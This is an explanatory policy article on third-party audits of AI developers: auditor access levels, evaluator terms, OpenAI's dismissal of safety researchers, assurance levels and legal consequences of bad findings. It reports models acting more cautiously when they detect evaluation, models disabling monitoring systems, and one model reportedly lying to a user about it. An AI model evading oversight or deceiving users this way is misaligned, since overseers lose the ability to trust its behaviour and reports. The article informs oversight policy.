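With black-box access, an auditor can send a model questions and read its answers, but can't look inside it. That is enough to discover, for example, that a model can write working attack code. Better black-box access includes versions without safety filters and the reasoning the model writes out before answering. Even then, if the model does badly on a test, the auditor can't easily tell whether it lacks the ability or is performing below it.

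Grey-box access adds a partial view of the company's systems, such as samples of test logs, records of how the company used its computers and some of the training data. The auditor can then rerun a sample of the company's tests to find out whether the company reported only favourable results. The auditor can also check that the model it examined is the one customers are using.

White-box access includes the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training) and its internal activity as it runs. An auditor with this access can train the model a little further to see whether a hidden ability emerges, or look for internal signs that the model is treating a scenario as a test.

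On-site access can show how people in the company behave. Take the developer that promised to review every alert about its AI agents within 24 hours. Testing the model would not show whether staff do this. Company records might show that they reviewed every alert on time, but an auditor who sat with the reviewers might learn that they mark alerts as reviewed without opening them. Chiodo says auditors "need access to people, primarily", and that a million documents are as useless to them as none.

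However, Chiodo points out that auditors who work on site, get a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays find it harder to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

### The terms evaluators have been getting

Time is often the tightest limit on an evaluation. Several evaluation organisations have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, disclosed that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then got only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get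 10 to 14 days' notice.

METR has had better access for some reviews. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic provided five passages removed from the public version of its risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the review anticipated, so outside scrutiny can improve what a company publishes even when no law requires that scrutiny.

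In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

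Edwards warned in September that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The final terms partly address this concern, because METR can describe in general terms what Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But the architecture exception could matter a lot, because if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, METR might notice the effect but be unable to explain the cause publicly.

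The same article describes three tiers of evaluator at Anthropic. METR is the only one in the top tier so far. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without approval, while SecureBio, in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. These terms come close to what the September letter asked for, but only for one organisation.

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. Unlike a bank, which can't remove its inspectors, Anthropic agreed to METR's presence voluntarily and could presumably end it.

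Developers take a risk when they give outsiders access. METR reported two security incidents of its own in August. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers accessed nothing sensitive, but an evaluator becomes a more attractive target once it has employee-like access at a leading developer.

### The OpenAI dismissals

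Auditors who interview staff also need those staff to feel free to answer. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute that was partly about contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that people at the company disagreed about the investigation's scope. Mia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from viewing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR wouldn't get enough access.

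On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood Research scientist who had worked on METR's investigation. OpenAI dismissed the three about a week later.

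According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for "the way I communicated with METR", but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the reason she heard was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

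OpenAI, however, says its investigation found that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She said Wang's access to the email account was not itself the problem. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company found a "pattern of misconduct" but has not published details.

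Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has good reason to protect its designs, and any company might dismiss staff for leaking them. But OpenAI has published no evidence that these three leaked designs, and the reasons they say they were given don't closely match its public explanation.

Future audits could suffer whichever account is true. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". The three also wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees. Their letter, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

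The Illinois act protects employees who disclose a violation, but it may not protect an engineer who explains to an auditor how the monitoring system works. Legislators could require each developer to set up an official channel to its auditor, and could forbid retaliation against anyone who uses it. This would also help developers, because it would be much clearer when an employee had gone outside the rules.

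### Why tests stop working

Even a well-placed auditor needs tests hard enough for the model being audited. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model with a time horizon above 16 hours, where METR's tasks no longer give reliable figures. METR could still recognise a much more capable model, but not say precisely how much more capable it was. It is working on longer tasks, but these take time to write and check, and models keep improving in the meantime.

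Tests can also miss kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. An auditor who had run the old tests before then could have truthfully reported that the model passed.

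If a model behaves more carefully when it thinks it is being evaluated, an auditor learns less about how it acts the rest of the time. In August, researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to give more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones don't, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, so auditors can't rely on the written reasoning to spot the effect.

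Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being audited. Steinhardt is not convinced, because reading random samples of past use doesn't help auditors anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need both records of real use, to see what a model has done, and tests, to explore what it might do.

The records may be incomplete. The Hans India reports that OpenAI has disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while working. In one of them, GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. If an agent can turn off the system that raises alerts, a log showing that staff reviewed every alert within 24 hours may leave out incidents that should have raised one. The Illinois auditor would need to check that the log is complete before counting late reviews.

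Testing is still useful despite these problems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current models aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, considers evaluation results among the best available evidence on whether models are safe.

### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues show how access and time limit what an auditor can conclude. Their January 2026 cost estimates are very uncertain.

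| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access, some company documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months; grey-box access, incident records, staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
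| 3, high | Several years; white-box access, continuous monitoring, any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, unannounced inspections, checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

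Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, outside evaluations resemble level 1. The Illinois audit is harder to place because it looks at the whole company, as audits at the higher levels typically do, but the act doesn't guarantee the auditor interviews or a chance to test the systems. An auditor with only the rights the act guarantees would have to rely heavily on the developer's records, as at level 1. It could still report truthfully that those records show 60 late reviews, but it would be much less able to detect altered records.

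The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to unredacted records, staff and systems, which could support level 2 or parts of level 3. But Brundage and colleagues require someone other than the company to fund level 3 audits, and the bill doesn't provide for this.

Finding trained people to do better audits will be harder than finding the money to pay them. Better audits would cost the companies involved little. A pool that paid for a $1 million level 2 audit of each of a dozen developers would need about $12 million a year, and METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August.

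## What each law requires after a bad finding

A company can leave a fault alone even after a skilled, independent auditor has correctly identified it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The table compares the tools each law provides. It includes the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, and California's rules for auditors, although no company there has to hire one.

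| Law | What the check covers | Who learns of a bad finding | What the company must do | Who can stop the system | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notified body | Whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements | The provider, the notifying authority and other notified bodies | Fix the system before selling it, or fix it to keep the certificate | The notified body before sale, by refusing a certificate; the market surveillance authority after sale | The body sets the deadline; an authority allows at most 15 working days |
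| EU AI Act, internal control | The same, but the provider checks itself | Nobody outside, unless the system poses a risk or causes a serious incident | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a faulty system | The market surveillance authority | Immediately; at most 15 working days after an authority's order |
| EU AI Act and Code, general-purpose models | Whether the risk is acceptable by the company's own criteria | The AI Office | Hold back or restrict the model if the company itself finds the risk unacceptable | The company; the Commission | Report due by release, or up to 15 business days later |
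| New York City | Impact ratios by sex and race | Anyone who finds the web page | Publish a summary | Nobody, on the ground of bias | Before using the tool |
| EU Digital Services Act | Whether the platform complied, including whether it reduces systemic risks | The Commission, the national regulator, then the public | Follow the recommendations or justify refusing | The Commission can order compliance; a court can block access in extreme cases | One month to respond, three to publish |
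| California (voluntary audits) | The company's internal controls | The client | Nothing | Nobody | No deadline |
| Illinois | Whether the developer followed its own plan and related rules | State officials and the public, with redactions | Publish the report | Nobody | 30 days |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Whether the developer followed its own plan | Officials and the public, mostly with redactions | Publish the report | A court, if the plan rules out the release | 30 days |
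| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Whether the safeguards are adequate | The Under Secretary, at the same time as the company; the public sees a redacted copy | Describe its response | The Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is imminent | 14 days to respond; 72 hours to refer an imminent risk |

### From publishing to suspending

The weakest requirement a law can impose after a bad finding is that the company publish it. A stronger law requires the company to explain what it will do about the finding, or why it will do nothing. A still stronger law requires the company to fix the fault, or to withhold the system from sale until it does. The strongest requirement is to suspend a system that customers already use.

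New York City and Illinois require only publication, although the Illinois attorney general can also seek a penalty if the audit reveals a broken promise. The Digital Services Act requires both publication and an explanation. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires correction instead, and authorities can keep a system off the market or remove it. The FRONTIER Act provides for publication and government intervention, but it doesn't clearly require the developer to correct anything.

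This ranking is by legal force, and commercial pressure can follow the opposite order. A company that is refused a certificate for its face-identification software has to fix the software, but the public never hears about the refusal. An employer in New York City doesn't have to fix anything, but it might rather be privately ordered to retrain its hiring tool than have to publish a ratio of 0.6 on its website.

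### A skipped test

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue promises in its framework to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help make biological weapons. In 2028 it releases a model without testing it because the responsible team is busy. An auditor discovers this four months later.

In Illinois, the auditor would report the deviation, and the attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million if the company had broken the law before. The Illinois General Assembly's text doesn't provide for court orders, so nobody would have to run the missing test, and the model could stay on sale without it.

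A careful reader might notice sooner that the biology test was missing, because Illinois also requires developers to publish, with each new model, a report summarising their risk assessments and the other steps they took under their frameworks. If the developer hid the omission with a misleading statement, that would be another violation. California requires a similar report and also penalises developers that break their own frameworks, but it has no auditor to find the omission if readers overlook it.

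The same failure could cost far more under the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. House bill text sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for each day a violation continues. If a court treated the missing test as a continuing violation, the maximum after four months would be about $120 million. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction ordering the developer to run the test.

In the EU, the Code of Practice requires signatories to test for this risk with outside evaluators as well as staff. The AI Office could notice the gap in the Model Report around the time of release, months before the Illinois auditor would. The Commission could then treat the omission as a breach of the AI Act, order the company to comply and fine it up to 3% of its turnover, or $300 million. However, the Act doesn't oblige the Commission to open a case.

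### Safeguards that are too weak

Suppose the developer runs every test and installs every filter it promised, but a skilled outsider can get past the filters in two hours and obtain instructions for making a dangerous virus.

The Illinois auditor would report that the developer had substantially complied. The auditor wouldn't have to test the filters, and even if it learned of the weakness, the developer would have no duty to fix it. But if the developer had publicly claimed that its filters were reliable, the ban on misleading statements would apply. The weakness would normally not be a violation in California or New York State either.

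Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier should find the weakness and recommend a fix. The developer would have to describe its response, and the Under Secretary would receive the verifier's opinion of that response. The Under Secretary could later order another assessment to check whether the developer had carried out the fix, but the bill provides no clear penalty for a developer that hasn't.

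That changes if the verifier considers a catastrophe imminent and refers the case to the Secretary. An emergency order must describe any corrective action that would end the danger, so the developer would have to take that action to get its model back on sale. But the verifier might never refer the case. The bill's only test is whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, so a verifier could accept weak filters on a very profitable model.

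The European rules give officials more discretion. The developer could still judge the risk acceptable and release the model, but the Commission could then evaluate the model itself. If it found serious and substantiated concern, it could require the developer to strengthen the filters, or to restrict or recall the model. Of the regimes in the table that cover general-purpose models, only the European one clearly lets an official order stronger filters without first proving a broken promise or an imminent catastrophe.

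### An impact ratio of 0.6

In the last example, an employer uses software to rank CVs, and women pass the screening at 60% of the rate for men. In New York City, the employer can publish the ratio and keep using the tool. The city can fine it for hiding the ratio but not for the ratio itself, though a rejected applicant could sue under discrimination law.

The EU AI Act will impose stronger duties from December 2027, but it won't require anyone outside the provider to calculate the ratio. The provider must look for bias before sale and fix what it finds. If an employer later discovers a disparity that breaks equality law, the provider must report it as a serious incident, and the authority can order a correction. But the Act doesn't set an acceptable ratio, so the provider could argue that a ratio of 0.6 reflects differences between the applicants. The high-risk rules don't apply if the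 same version was already on sale before the deadline.

New York City requires bias audits to report specific figures but doesn't require employers to act on a bad result. The EU AI Act requires providers to correct a system that doesn't comply, but it doesn't specify a bias figure they must calculate. A law with both requirements would protect job applicants better.

The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act would do nothing here, because discriminatory hiring isn't a catastrophic risk as they define it.

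### The case for binding consequences

Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argued that reviewing a model isn't meaningful oversight if the review has no consequences. The White House plan would have let federal officials examine new models without necessarily blocking any. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance* (2023) points out more generally that identifying and assessing risks does not by itself ensure that anyone avoids them.

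The Digital Services Act provides some evidence for this view. X rejected its auditor's recommendations on systemic risk, and Pornhub refused for a second year to verify the age of all its users. Both companies explained their decisions, but no one had to approve the explanations. Negative conclusions became rarer in the second round of audits, so some platforms may have fixed smaller faults without being ordered to. The improvement is hard to measure, though, because auditors withheld some opinions.

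Research on pollution gives a similar warning. Besides their experiment with auditors in Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran another with the same regulator, published as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They doubled the rate of government inspections at a random group of plants, whose compliance improved only slightly. Their explanation was that the extra visits, assigned at random, found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own visits did, and the regulator saved its heavy penalties for extreme polluters, so most plants could expect little punishment. The reformed audits in the earlier experiment did reduce pollution, but those auditors reported honest readings to a regulator with the power to close a plant.

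Supporters of binding consequences also worry about false assurance. In the weak-filter example, the developer could advertise a clean Illinois audit while its model remained dangerous. Women who received PIP's breast implants had similar false assurance, because the implants carried a CE mark and a reputable certifier had approved the company's quality system.

This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a duty to correct faults does nothing about a fault that the auditor missed or never had to look for. Such a duty might also make a clean report more persuasive. A broader audit, or a prominent statement of what the auditor didn't examine, would address false assurance more directly.

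### The case against

One objection is that private firms shouldn't have the power to decide whether other companies may sell their products. European product law already gives notified bodies part of that power, subject to appeal, and the PIP case shows that they can use it badly. But none of the laws in the table lets a private auditor take a system off the market once people are using it.

American courts would probably require a public official to make such a decision. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted a private company's role in running a federal fund that subsidises phone and internet service, because the FCC kept control and the company only advised it. The same arrangement would work for audits, with the auditor recommending a fix and an official deciding whether to order it.

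Governments could also assess the systems themselves instead of relying on private firms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent, because there are only about five frontier developers. But governments would need to offer salaries that compete with the developers', which they have rarely managed to do.

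Another objection to an automatic ban is that the measurements aren't good enough. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A ban based on a poor test could keep a useful medical model off the market for months. Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's SB 53, describe the wider problem as an "evidence dilemma," in which acting too early can entrench policies that don't work and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm.

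The objection is strong when an audit finds weak safeguards, because two competent assessors may disagree about how likely a disaster is. It is much weaker when an audit finds that the developer skipped a test it had promised, because the developer either ran the test or didn't. Legislators can therefore make the consequences of a broken promise automatic and let an official who hears both sides judge whether safeguards are adequate.

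Difficulty of measurement can also be an excuse for leaving a type of discrimination out of an audit. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) reports that when advocates asked why New York City's audits left out disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. A tool that rejects every applicant who took time off work for medical treatment could therefore get a perfect score on the audit.

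Opponents also warn that companies facing real consequences will look for lenient auditors or reveal less. Stronger consequences would increase that temptation, but weak ones haven't removed it, and companies are already free to act on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select. X replaced a critical auditor although the worst immediate consequence of the audit was having to write a reply. Some New York employers paid for bias audits and then kept them private, when the only duty was to publish them.

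The concern about secrecy matters more where access is voluntary. Anthropic lets METR's staff work inside the company and publish without Anthropic's approval. If any serious criticism from METR automatically halted a release, Anthropic would have a reason to end the arrangement, and competitors would have a reason never to start one. Lawmakers would have to create a legal right of access before they introduced automatic penalties, or at the same time.

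There is also evidence that companies are less likely to keep promises made under threat. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law, in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor records were less likely to follow through. The study suggests that fines alone won't make developers follow their frameworks, and that officials need to keep checking. Short and Toffel also concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

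Finally, opponents argue that publicity, lawsuits and insurance already push companies to fix what auditors find. Publicity sometimes does. An earlier audit had shown that software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women from photographs. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, tested new versions and found that the error rates for these women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

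No law required those improvements, but the auditors were academics not hired by the companies, and their results were simple and widely reported. New York City's audits have none of these advantages, and the Center for Democracy and Technology concludes that the city's law appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed how employers behave. A redacted report on internal controls at an AI developer will probably get less attention than a racial gap in face software.

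Lawsuits come after the harm, and a developer might not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harms would give a developer's other duties consequences, but that someone still has to turn the principle into a workable standard. In California, an audit is only "relevant" in such a lawsuit. Insurers could demand audits and repairs as a condition of cover, but the Financial Times reported in late 2025 that several large American insurers, including Great American and WR Berkley, had instead asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their policies.

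### Designs in between

Legislators can choose something between a report that a company can ignore and an auditor who can shut the company down. The simplest compromise is respond-or-explain, which the Digital Services Act uses. The company must either act on the findings or explain why it won't, and its refusal goes on record, so a regulator or journalist can compare the explanation with what the company does later. The weakness is that a poor explanation satisfies the law as well as a good one. The FRONTIER Act would improve on this by having the verifier judge each response, but the developer wouldn't have to publish the exchange. A law could combine the two by requiring the company to publish its answer along with the verifier's opinion of it.

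Deadlines for fixes are stricter, and the EU AI Act sets them for high-risk systems. A deadline suits a fault with a known repair, such as a missing test or poor instructions. It works less well for an AI agent that has learned to get around monitoring, because there may be no known way to repair that in 15 working days. The company would then have to withdraw the agent or restrict what it can do. That may be the right result, but an official should choose it deliberately instead of setting a deadline that nobody can meet. Whether the Democratic House will pair audits with compulsory fixes is an open question for the new Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Trahan has not yet published the text of her revised bill.

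When findings go to a regulator automatically, the company does not decide whether to report them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would have to report an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours. The EU AI Act requires a notified body to tell its notifying authority when it refuses a certificate, and under the Digital Services Act every audit report goes to the Commission. In Illinois, the attorney general receives every report, but with the company's redactions.

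A referral achieves little if nobody has time to read it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong, lists the many jobs the bill gives the Under Secretary, from writing rules for verifiers to reviewing every incident report from developers. The bill creates this position in a definition. It doesn't set up an office, and the only funding it provides is from developers' registration fees. New York City had a similar problem when it gave DCWP an audit law to enforce without new resources.

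The decision after a bad finding depends less on judgement if, before testing, the company or a regulator writes down what result would be unacceptable and what would follow. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers already do this in their own frameworks. When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer applies safeguards and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to set such criteria and hold back a model that fails them. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must test against thresholds they set beforehand. Illinois requires developers to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe the safeguards they apply.

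The advantage is that the auditor checks compliance, which is simpler than judging adequacy. If a developer writes that it won't release a model that helps novices make a virus in more than 10% of trials, and a test shows 15%, the auditor only has to compare the two numbers. If the developer released the model anyway, it would risk a fine in Illinois, and a judge could enforce the promise under the FRONTIER Act.

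All these laws let the company choose the threshold, and Illinois and the FRONTIER Act also let it change the threshold as long as it publishes a justification. Requiring companies to announce a weaker threshold 90 days before it takes effect would stop them from using it to pass a model that had just failed.

A public threshold would be harder to change, and one already exists for hiring tools. American agencies have used the four-fifths rule since 1978 to flag selection methods that deserve a closer look. New York City could require any employer whose tool scores below 0.8 to publish evidence that the tool predicts job performance, or to stop using it within a fixed time. The employer in the example could still defend its ratio of 0.6, but it would have to do so before rejecting another year's applicants.
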